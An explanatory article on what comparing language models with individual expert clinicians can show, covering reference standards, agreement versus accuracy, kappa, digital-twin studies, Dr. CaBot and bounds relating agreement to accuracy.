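# Testing language models against individual expert clinicians: what agreement with one expert can show

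## Exams, experts and reference standards: the basic terms

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Doctors and patients now ask them about symptoms, test results and treatments, and researchers have tested in many ways how far the answers can be trusted. Most tests use exam questions with a fixed answer key. In some, one clinician or a few recognised authorities work through the same cases as the model, and the researchers measure how closely the model's answers match theirs.

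One reason for these comparisons is that leading models now score near the top of licensing-style exams. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 96.86% on 1,273 such questions. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the strongest models scored above the human-expert baseline on the same set. Evaluators therefore looked for tests closer to practice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews many of these tests.

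### One patient, four tests

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two hours of pressure in his chest. He smokes and takes tablets for high blood pressure. His first electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) looks normal, and so does his first blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Troponin can take hours to rise, so one normal result this early does not rule out a heart attack. A language model, given this case, rates a heart attack as unlikely and recommends repeating both tests after three hours and sending the man home if they are still normal.

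Researchers could score that answer in at least four ways.

- They could turn the case into an exam question with four possible next steps, where the key is "repeat the troponin". The model picks it and gets full marks. Nobody asks whether the man should stay overnight. (Without the four options the model would have to come up with the step itself, which is a harder test with the same key. Nananukul and Kejriwal run both versions.)
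- They could compare the model's plan with one written by a single emergency physician, Dr A. She would repeat the troponin too, but she would also keep the man in overnight whatever the result. The plans match on the blood test and differ on admission, so whether the model "agrees with Dr A" depends on which part the researchers compare.
- They could ask ten emergency physicians. Six would admit him and four would do what the model proposed. If the majority decides, the model is wrong. If it earns credit in proportion to the votes, it gets 0.4.
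- They could wait and see what the patient had. The second troponin comes back far above normal, and the cardiologists confirm a heart attack. The model's diagnosis was wrong, although its plan would have caught the error.

The follow-up result is the most reliable of these for judging the diagnosis, but it bears only indirectly on the plan. If the second troponin had been normal, that alone would not have shown that sending the man home was a sensible risk.

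### Reference standards

The model's answer stayed the same throughout, but the reference standard changed. A reference standard is whatever the researchers count as the correct answer. Dr A's plan is a single-expert standard, and the ten physicians' votes, once combined by some rule, are a panel standard.

Diagnostic research uses the term more strictly. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, define a clinical reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. They keep "gold standard" for a reference standard that is free of error. (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extend the checklist to tests that use AI.)

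What should a researcher do when no such method is at hand? The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, has advice on this for the makers of tests with a yes-or-no result. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) has no binding force, but it sets out a useful order of preference:

1. If a reference standard exists, use it.
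2. If applying it to every patient is impractical, apply it to some of them and adjust the estimates.
3. If none exists, see whether an expert panel can construct one, ideally before anyone collects a specimen and in any case independently of the new test's results.
4. If that fails too, report agreement with some other method, and do not present it as accuracy.

Dr A's opinion ranks lowest as a reference standard for whether the man is having a heart attack, because a better method exists. But no blood test can settle whether he should stay overnight, and for that question a panel's considered criteria may be the best possible standard.

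Even the strict sense of the term depends on experts. According to the FDA guidance, opinion and practice in the medical community determine which method counts as the best available, and an accepted standard is sometimes known to be in error. But those experts choose a method before they know any particular patient's result, whereas a single-expert standard relies on one person's judgment of each case.

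### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement, or concordance, is the share of cases in which two sources give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer is right by a standard independent of the person or model under test. The two are easy to confuse, and the FDA guidance has a worked example of the problem. In it, a new test and an existing comparison method each classify 220 patients, and a reference standard then establishes who has the condition.

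| New test | Comparison method | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two methods agree on 211 of the 220 patients, or 95.9%, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. They disagree on the other 9 patients, where the new test is right 8 times and the comparison method once. In total, the new test is right for 212 patients and the comparison method for 205. Someone who saw only the first three columns would count all nine disagreements as errors by the new test, even though it was right on eight of them.

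The same arithmetic applies when a language model replaces the new test and Dr A replaces the comparison method. If the model is better than Dr A, its answers will differ from hers where it avoids her mistakes, and if it is worse, they will differ where it makes mistakes of its own. FDA states that no statistical method can distinguish these two situations from the agreement figures alone. To distinguish them, someone has to find out what the patients actually had.

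The guidance advises against rechecking only the patients on whom the two methods disagree. In the example, a referee would review the nine disagreements, and the comparison method's result would be corrected wherever the referee rejected it. This raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the seven errors that both methods share stay hidden because nobody rechecks the cases on which they agree. The recount can also only move patients from disagreement to agreement, so even replacing the referee with a coin toss would raise the figure.

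### Reliability and validity

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe reliability, a separate concept, as the ability of an assessment to distinguish between patients within a particular population, and link it to how well the results can be replicated under different conditions. Researchers study it by showing the same cases twice to one clinician, which measures her self-consistency, or once to each of several clinicians. They also test models repeatedly. For example, Freyer and colleagues put every question three times to one class of the models they tested.

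Suppose Dr A admitted every patient with chest pain. She would be perfectly self-consistent and would agree perfectly with any colleague who did the same. But her decisions would not distinguish the patients who need a bed from those who do not, so they would have no reliability in Vanbelle and colleagues' sense.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. Suppose a model agrees with Dr A on 95 of 100 chest-pain cases. This is decent evidence that it would agree with her on the next hundred cases of the same kind. Concluding that it would decide *well* on them also requires evidence that Dr A's own decisions are good. Clinical competence is the ability to make decisions that serve patients well across the cases a clinician would meet, so concluding that the model has it requires evidence from many cases that have nothing to do with chest pain.

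Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies this idea to medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) built from licensing exams, and argues that researchers should check their construct validity with real clinical data before relying on the scores. The problem is not limited to medicine, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, reports widespread gaps in construct validity.

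The choice of cases also affects external validity, which the FDA guidance defines as the degree to which a study's results reflect real-world performance among the patients the test is for. A study of only the very ill and the very healthy leaves out the people in between, who are usually the hardest to diagnose, so its results overstate the test's accuracy. A set of vignettes (short written patient cases) with only textbook presentations would have the same problem.

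### Kappa: agreement corrected for chance

Two clinicians who both admit most of their patients will often agree without having noticed the same things. Kappa is the usual correction for this. If $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ the proportion expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

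Now suppose two clinicians, Dr A and Dr B, each decide whether to admit the same 100 patients. Each admits 70, and they make the same decision for 80, so their observed agreement is 0.80. This means they both admit 60 patients, both send 20 home, and disagree on the other 20, of whom Dr A admits 10 and Dr B admits the other 10.

For the chance figure, imagine that each clinician keeps to a 70% admission rate but decides without looking at the patient. Both would admit with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would send the patient home with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

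$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = \frac{0.22}{0.42} \approx 0.52$$

Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reading kappa through the disagreements, which is often more intuitive. The two clinicians disagreed on 20 patients, slightly under half the 42 expected by chance.

A value of 0.52 is "moderate" on the widely used scale from Landis and Koch, which applies that label to anything from 0.41 to 0.60. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently surgeons classify broken shoulders, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary. With only 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, running from roughly 0.34 to 0.71, or from "fair" to "substantial".

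Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. The calculation above gives Cohen's kappa, the most common version, which uses each clinician's own admission rate. Another version calculates chance agreement as if each clinician decided by tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and the same 100 decisions yield a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. If the two clinicians still agree on 80 of 100 patients but each admits 90, chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The low value reflects a real disagreement, since the two never agree on whom to send home, but kappas from a chest-pain clinic and a general ward are hard to compare because their patients differ.

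For these reasons the FDA guidance discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, and recommends reporting the full table and separate agreement figures for positive and negative results. In the original example, Dr B admits 60 of the 70 patients whom Dr A admits (86%), but sends home only 20 of the 30 whom Dr A sends home (67%). Dr B therefore disagrees more often about the patients Dr A sends home, which neither the 80% agreement nor the kappa of 0.52 shows. Kappa also corrects only for chance agreement, so both doctors could still be wrong about many of the 80 patients they agree on.

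### Three jobs for an expert

So far Dr A has mostly supplied the answers. Clinicians in these studies also serve as competitors and graders, and "the model matched the doctor" means something different for each role.

When the clinician writes the standard, she decides what counts as correct. She may write a plan for each case, as Dr A did, or a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians write the rubrics and weight each point from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician then reviews the result. The paper describes this review as turning one expert's opinion into specialty consensus, but that term overstates agreement between two people. A match with this kind of standard means that the model gave the answers the author had in mind. Her own answers are correct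 by definition, so the model cannot outscore her, and it loses marks wherever it corrects one of her mistakes.

When the clinician is a competitor, the clinician and the model take the same test and are scored against another standard, so the model can win. But a match here means only that their scores are equal, and their answers can still be very different. If Dr A and the model each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, they agree on all 100 if they missed the same 20, but on only 60 if they missed a different 20 each.

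The conditions under which clinicians answer also matter. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, scores physicians' and models' replies on the same rubrics. The physicians wrote their replies during routine work under time pressure, so the researchers treat them as a baseline for ordinary practice, not as the best that doctors can do. For 200 cases, the researchers also collected replies from physicians who had ample time and free access to reference works.

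A clinician acting as grader judges answers that others have written. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors compare answers on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness without knowing which model wrote each one. Three of the four researchers, including Kocaman, work for John Snow Labs, whose own models were in the comparison. A good result from a grader means that she approved of an answer or preferred it to the alternative, even if she would have written something different. Dr A might accept the three-hour plan for the man with chest pain as reasonable practice while still wanting to keep him in overnight. The plan could therefore pass with her as grader but fail if she were the author of the answer it had to match.

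Clinicians take a long time to apply rubrics, so researchers often have a language model grade the answers and check its marks against a doctor's. In that case, "the model matched the doctor" refers to their marks, and the claim may rest on a correlation, which Jiang and colleagues warn is not the same as chance-corrected agreement. A model that gave every answer exactly two points more than Dr A would correlate perfectly with her but never give the same mark.

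## What it means for a model to resemble a particular expert

If a supplier tells a hospital that its model "answers like Dr A", the supplier could mean that the model makes the same decisions as she does, gives findings the same weight, or writes in the same style. A model can do any one of these without doing the other two.

### Decisions, reasons and style

Resemblance in decisions is the easiest to check, because it is agreement on what to do, but the model and the expert may agree for different reasons. For example, Dr A might keep patients with chest pain in overnight if they smoke, while the model keeps them in if they take tablets for high blood pressure. In a clinic where nearly all the smokers take the tablets and hardly anyone else does, the two will agree about almost every patient. The 58-year-old man with chest pain smokes and takes the tablets, so both rules give the same decision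 for him, but they would give different decisions for a smoker who doesn't take the tablets.

A model can also assess a patient's risk as an expert does and still reach a different decision. Dr A and the model might use the same findings, give them the same weight, and both put the man's risk of a heart attack at 3%. If Dr A admits anyone above 2% and the model recommends admission only above 5%, she will admit him but the model will recommend sending him home.

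Style covers wording, length, tone and the order of the content. Suppose the supplier trains the model on ten years of Dr A's clinic letters. The model reproduces her short sentences and her closing questions to the family doctor. But it also recommends a drug she stopped prescribing two years ago, because most of the letters are older than that. A colleague who has read hundreds of her letters might not notice the error.

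Reasons are the hardest of these to compare, because the reasons Dr A writes down may not be the ones that led to her decision. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) distinguishes the reasons that explain why someone acted from the reasons that justify the act, and a letter to a colleague consists mostly of justification. A model's written explanation may likewise not reflect how it reached its answer. One way around this is to change only a single finding in a vignette. If changing the patient from a smoker to a non-smoker changes Dr A's answer but not the model's, they relied on smoking to different degrees, whatever reasons they gave.

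### Correcting for the expert's own inconsistency

Dr A will not always agree with herself when she judges the same case twice. If she repeats her earlier answer in only 80 of 100 cases, a model can't reasonably be expected to match her in all 100. The usual correction divides the model's agreement with her by her agreement with herself. A model that matches her in 72% of cases then scores 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

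Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, brought this correction into the study of language models that imitate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave a model each transcript and told it to imitate that person. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The models picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The average ratio of model accuracy to participant consistency was 0.85.

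The ratio is easy to misread, because it takes no account of chance. Suppose another doctor is so erratic that she repeats her own yes-or-no decisions only 55% of the time. A coin toss will match her in 50% of cases and score 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91, slightly better than the model of Dr A. Subtracting chance agreement from both numbers fixes this. If Dr A's decisions are also yes-or-no and chance agreement is 50%, her model scores

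$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.80 - 0.50} \approx 0.73$$

and the coin scores zero.

This makes a difference to the results of Park and colleagues. In a revised version of the study, they used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it the participants' answers to other surveys as well as the interviews. The model matched participants' answers 72.8% of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the plain ratio rises to 0.92. But always picking the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the model gets about two-thirds of the way to the participants' own consistency.

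The ratio can also go above 1. Suppose Dr A has a usual answer to each yes-or-no case and gives it 89% of the time, but gives the other answer when she is tired or distracted. Two of her answers to the same case will match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 89% of the time, for a ratio of 1.11. The model would match her answers more often than she does herself because it leaves out her lapses, which is one reason why a model of a judge can outperform the judge.

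If Dr A remembers the cases at the retest, she will repeat her answers more often than she would with new patients, and the model will look worse than it should by comparison. If a new guideline comes out between the two sittings, she will repeat them less often, and the model will look better than it should.

### Telling one expert from another

A model can have a high ratio without having learned anything specific to Dr A. Suppose it matches her decisions in 72% of cases and those of her colleague Dr B in 71%. It has then learned how doctors in that specialty decide, and the supplier could describe it as a model of Dr B with almost equal justification.

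Only the cases on which the two doctors differ can show whether the model resembles one more than the other. Say they each make a yes-or-no decision on 200 patients and agree on 160. The model's answers on those 160 affect both match rates equally, which leaves 40 informative cases. Match rates of 72% and 71% mean that it agreed with Dr A on 21 of those 40 and with Dr B on 19, about what chance would produce. If it had agreed with Dr A on 32 of them, the match rates would have been 77.5% and 65.5%, and there would be some evidence that it resembles her in particular.

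Most of the evidence on whether models can pass such a test comes from "digital twins", which are language models given a lot of information about a real person so they can answer as that person would. The people imitated in these studies are members of the public answering surveys, so the results apply only loosely to doctors, but I know of no reason to expect models to do better at imitating doctors.

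The largest public collection of this kind is *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which holds the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. Digital twins built from these answers predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when retested. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They compared the full twins with models given much less information.

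| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the scale, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 gets 0.833. Giving the twin the person's 500 answers improved accuracy by almost nothing over giving it the 14 demographic facts, and by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but it stayed low.

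Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, whereas Park and colleagues had calculated it across questions for each person. The choice would matter a great deal with doctors. Correlating Dr A's answers with the model's across 100 patients mostly tests whether the model can identify which patients give cause for concern, as any competent doctor can. To test whether the model can distinguish cautious doctors from others, the correlation would have to be calculated across 100 doctors for one patient.

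Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, make the same point with a thought experiment. If the answers from a set of twins have the right average, shuffling those answers at random among the people keeps the average right but removes any information about individuals. The researchers also reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the *Twin-2K-500* data and found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who departed from the average. Twins of the ten emergency physicians could likewise reproduce the six-to-four vote for admitting the man with chest pain and still get most of the individual votes wrong.

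The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging, because it shows that a model can pick up something specific to an individual. They compared each simulation with the person it represented and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations built only from demographic facts agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations that used interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

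The result may differ from Peng and colleagues' partly because of how closely the personal information related to the questions. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey items and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. If this relevance matters, a model that has seen 500 of Dr A's chest-pain decisions might predict her next one well but predict poorly how she would handle a rash.

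What people tell an interviewer may also be a poor guide to what they do. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, including one in which they decided how much money to share with a stranger. None of the simulations prompted with personal information predicted those choices better than the sample average. A model built from Dr A's lectures and textbook chapters could similarly fail to predict the decisions she makes at three in the morning.

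### Dr. CaBot and the case conferences

The best-known attempt to imitate expert reasoning in medicine copies many experts rather than one. Since 1923 the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each conference, an outside expert, called the discussant, receives a description of a difficult case and argues towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. The patient's own doctors then reveal the answer. Researchers have long used these cases to test diagnostic programs, including INTERNIST-1.

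Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a system called Dr. CaBot to act as the discussant. It retrieves the discussions of the two most similar cases from more than 6,000 past cases and is instructed to reproduce their style. It then searches about 1.6 million medical journal abstracts, up to 25 times, and writes its own discussion with citations. The researchers discouraged bullet points and concluding sections, which the published discussions lack, and told the model to include "uh" and "um" in the spoken version.

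Five internal medicine physicians then read pairs of discussions, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the original discussant, and tried to say which was which. Across 31 pairs, or 62 texts, they identified the author correctly 16 times, or 26%, where guessing would give 50%. The 46 errors include one case marked "unsure".

The physicians were right less than half the time, which suggests that they noticed real differences between Dr. CaBot's text and the discussant's but attributed them to the wrong source. One physician credited Dr. CaBot's text with "human speech patterns" and the discussant's with "AI speech patterns". Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians could not distinguish the two, but physicians who couldn't would be right about half the time. The effective sample is 31 choices rather than 62, since anyone who knows that each pair contains one text of each kind makes a single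 choice per pair. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 43%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

In a separate test, the researchers gave Dr. CaBot the referral letters of 72 patients who had applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme, after earlier doctors had failed to diagnose them. The abstract reports that it identified the working diagnosis in 50 of them, but that figure counts cases where it named the correct broad category of disease. It named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46, and its top pick was correct in 35.

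The 46 of 62 result concerns authorship and mainly reflects style. The 50 of 72 result concerns diagnosis, and there was no discussant's text for those patients that a model could resemble. A fluent essay that reached the wrong diagnosis could do well on the first test, while a bare list containing the right gene would do well on the second, though no one would mistake it for an expert's writing. The two tests also used different models, OpenAI's o3 for the essays and the newer GPT-5.4 for the undiagnosed patients.

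The second figure also measures accuracy only in part. The network had reached a diagnosis through its own evaluation for 26 of the 72 patients, and Dr. CaBot named the right category for 16 of these and the specific diagnosis for 13. For the other 46, the standard was the network's leading hypothesis from reading the records, so a match shows agreement with other experts. Some referral letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a subset of 26 cases where the letter did not, Dr. CaBot named the right category in 10 and the specific diagnosis or gene in 8.

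Unlike the previous two tests, one of the ten tasks in CPC-Bench compares the model's reasons with a discussant's. Buckley and colleagues built this benchmark from 7,102 of these conferences. The model lists its possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and another language model checks the list against the discussant's. An entry might be "heart attack; normal troponin; counts against". Recall is the share of the discussant's entries that the model also gave, and precision is the share of the model's entries that the discussant also gave. This is a fairly direct measure of resemblance in reasons, but it records only whether a finding counts for or against a diagnosis, not how heavily the discussant weighed it. Precision also falls when the model gives a sound reason that the discussant left out.

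Readers can compare Dr. CaBot with a named expert in one published case. In October 2025 the journal printed Dr. CaBot's discussion of the case alongside one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician well known for his diagnostic skill. Caruso reports in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, a Harvard Medical School news article, that the system reasoned differently from Dhaliwal but reached a comparable final diagnosis. The journal's editors noted that nobody had checked the AI discussion for correctness.

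### An earlier test with one philosopher

Dr. CaBot's readers had to tell a machine from a doctor, but did not have to recognise any particular doctor. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports a harder test, in which readers had to recognise answers by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on Dennett's works. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four answers from the model for each. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

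Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time.

The Dennett experiment is a better test of resemblance to an individual, because the judges knew his work and could object that an answer was wrong *for Dennett*. Some of the model's answers had his voice but misstated his views, just as a letter can sound like Dr A but prescribe the wrong drug. A medical version would ask Dr A's close colleagues to pick her plan out of five, with the other four written in her style. GPT-3 is a very old model, and a current one would probably fool more judges on style.

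### How researchers score similarity

When the answers are free text, someone has to decide how similar they are. The oldest automatic scores count shared words, which works badly for clinical advice. They would rate "keep him in overnight" as more similar to "do not keep him in overnight" than to "admit for observation until morning", which gives the same advice in different words.

Newer scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTwin*, used them to score digital twins of more than 8,500 people, comparing the twins' answers to questions about health with the people's real answers. But two answers to the same question can score high just because they are on the same topic. Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026), in *Intelligence without intuition*,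 a study of models reasoning about low-back pain, warn that some embeddings give high similarity scores even to dissimilar sentences, and they checked theirs for this problem first. Comparing scores with a baseline also helps. Chen and colleagues included a condition in which the model was given no information about the person, and a real answer from someone else would serve the same purpose.

Different measures of how closely a model resembles a therapist can give very different scores for the same remarks. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) transcribed 17 role-played sessions by licensed professionals and had five fairly small models write the therapist's next remark. No model scored above 1.31 on BLEU, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. All five scored between 83 and 86 on BERTScore,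 which uses embeddings, and above 90 on "consistency", which means only that the remark does not contradict the therapist's.

In one session, the therapist said simply that it was difficult to get through, while one model praised the client's belief in resilience and asked which strategies had worked. The two remarks don't contradict each other, but they do different things for the client.

Bedi and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the therapists and the models from 0 to 6 on six counselling skills. The therapists scored higher than the models on five, but two models beat them on the sixth, helping clients to reach their own conclusions. The grades bore little relation to the embedding scores. Llama 3 with access to therapy guidelines had a higher BERTScore than Qwen without them (84.8 against 83.9), but a lower grade for understanding the client (2.00 against 3.53). A skill grade therefore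 cannot be used to measure resemblance, since a model can raise its grade by being less like the therapist.

Human raters have weaknesses too. Pistrițu, Pahomeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis*, asked 13 specialists to rate how similar six chatbots' answers were to a published position statement on the disease. Chatbots that wrote longer answers got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.92 between average length and average rating. Length may have impressed the raters, or longer answers may have covered more of the statement's points. It is hard to tell which with only six chatbots, especially as the lowest-rated one had answered in Russian through Google Translate. The researchers also point out that the ratings reflect perceived similarity, not factual accuracy.

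Raters may also disagree about what good reasoning is. Knauer and colleagues asked five physiotherapists to rate three models' reasoning and describe how it differed from their own. The median ratings were 8 or 9 out of 10, but when describing the differences, the physiotherapists mostly said that the models lacked intuition. Their ratings of conceptual reasoning showed no agreement (a reliability of 0.00, where 1 is perfect). Some of that may be because the models were about equally good, which leaves few differences for raters to agree on. Still, the five physiotherapists' average rating would be weak evidence that a model reasons like any one of them.

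Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one, and its verdicts matched physicians' on 86% of 1,467 lists. That 86% does not apply to judging whether two arguments rest on the same reasons, which is a much looser question than whether a list contains a known diagnosis.

Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, compared models with a group of experts instead of scoring their similarity to any one person. Three experts from a pool of seven answered structured questions about each of 24 research papers on a virus and breast cancer. The researchers then added a model's answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement within the group fell. Agreement did not fall with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Gemini models were more lenient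 than the experts in judging whether a paper met the criteria for a cancer-causing microbe. A model that passes this test fits in with the group, but finding out whether it sided with one member would require going back to the questions on which the experts disagreed, as with Dr A and Dr B.

### Chatbots in a named doctor's name

Some companies and authors offer chatbots that answer in the name of a living doctor. The physician and wellness author Deepak Chopra, for instance, has put his name to one that draws on his writings. Research offers little support for claims that such products faithfully reproduce the doctor. Peng and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had directly tested whether digital twins can stand in for the people they imitate, the one by Park and colleagues and *Twin-2K-500*. Both used members of the public, and neither tested a doctor's decisions about patients.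 To show that a replica decides as its doctor does, a seller would need to give both the same new cases, repeat the cases with the doctor some weeks later, and also give them to a colleague.

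## Whether agreeing with one expert shows clinical competence

Say that a supplier tests its model on 100 new chest-pain cases, and it makes the same decision as Dr A in 90 of them. The supplier tells a hospital that the model is a competent judge of chest pain. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Dr A is competent on cases like these.
2. The model agrees with her.
3. It agrees because it shares her competence, and not because it shares her errors, her habits or her admission rate.
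4. The agreement will hold on cases that nobody has tested.

The comparison directly supports only the claim that the model agrees with Dr A, and the other claims need separate evidence. Even high agreement may not show that the model used any information about the patients. If Dr A admitted 90 of the 100 patients, a program that admitted everyone would match her in 90 cases, with a kappa of zero.

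### Whether the expert is right

An experienced, well-regarded clinician can still be poor at a particular task. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. A model that matched the overall ratings perfectly would have been just as poor at predicting survival as the doctors' ratings were.

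Competence can also vary with the patients. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists used each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the actual diagnoses ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, and which psychologists were most and least accurate varied from one hospital's patients to the next.

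Researchers can check Dr A's diagnoses against confirmed ones. This check is more useful when it draws on similar earlier cases and the test cases have no known outcome yet. If the test cases already have confirmed diagnoses, researchers can score the model against those and leave Dr A out.

When there are no outcomes, comparing the expert with her colleagues can provide a weaker check on her accuracy. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) used data on 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 40 dermatologists judging images of skin lesions, where follow-up had shown which patients had cancer. Doctors who agreed more often with their colleagues were also more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the dermatologists. This did not hold for cases on which the majority was wrong. An expert who differs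 from her colleagues may also be more accurate than they are. In Goldberg's study, formulas that imitated psychologists who departed from the group average were either much more or much less accurate than the other formulas.

### What the agreement figure implies about accuracy

Suppose the hospital does know how accurate Dr A is. Let $a$ be the probability that she is right, $g$ the probability that the model agrees with her, and $m$ the probability that the model is right. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. If the model alone is right in a share $w$ of all cases, and Dr A alone is right in a share $l$, then

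$$m = a + w - l$$

In the FDA's example of 220 patients, this gives 205 + 8 − 1 = 212 correct results for the new test.

An agreement study gives the total share of disagreements, $1-g$, but not how they divide. In the worst case Dr A is right in all of them, and the model's accuracy is $a-(1-g)$, or $a+g-1$. (If that is negative, the minimum is zero.)

In the best case the model is right wherever it can be. It can only gain on Dr A where she is wrong, which limits $w$ to $1-a$. If there are no more disagreements than she has errors, they can all be gains, and the model's accuracy is $a+(1-g)$. If there are more, the surplus $a-g$ must fall on cases that she got right, and the model's accuracy is $1-(a-g)$. Both results fit into one expression:

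$$\max(0,\ a+g-1)\ \le\ m\ \le\ 1-|a-g|$$

If Dr A is right 80% of the time and the model agrees with her 90% of the time, the model's accuracy is between 70% and 90%. The same agreement rate could therefore come from a model that is clearly worse than she is or clearly better.

Within that range, a model that copies Dr A's yes-or-no decisions but flips one in ten at random would have an accuracy of about 0.74. In 100 cases, it would disagree with her on about ten. She would be right in about eight of those and wrong in about two, so the model's accuracy would be 0.80 + 0.02 − 0.08. If there were more than two possible answers, the model could also be wrong in the two cases that she got wrong, and its accuracy would be between 0.72 and 0.74.

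A flawless model would agree with Dr A on only the 80 cases she got right, while a perfect copy of her, errors included, would agree on all 100. Ranking by agreement puts the perfect copy first, the careless copy second and the flawless model last, although the flawless model makes no mistakes and the careless copy makes 26.

The possible agreement with Dr A depends on the model's accuracy as follows:

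| Model's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

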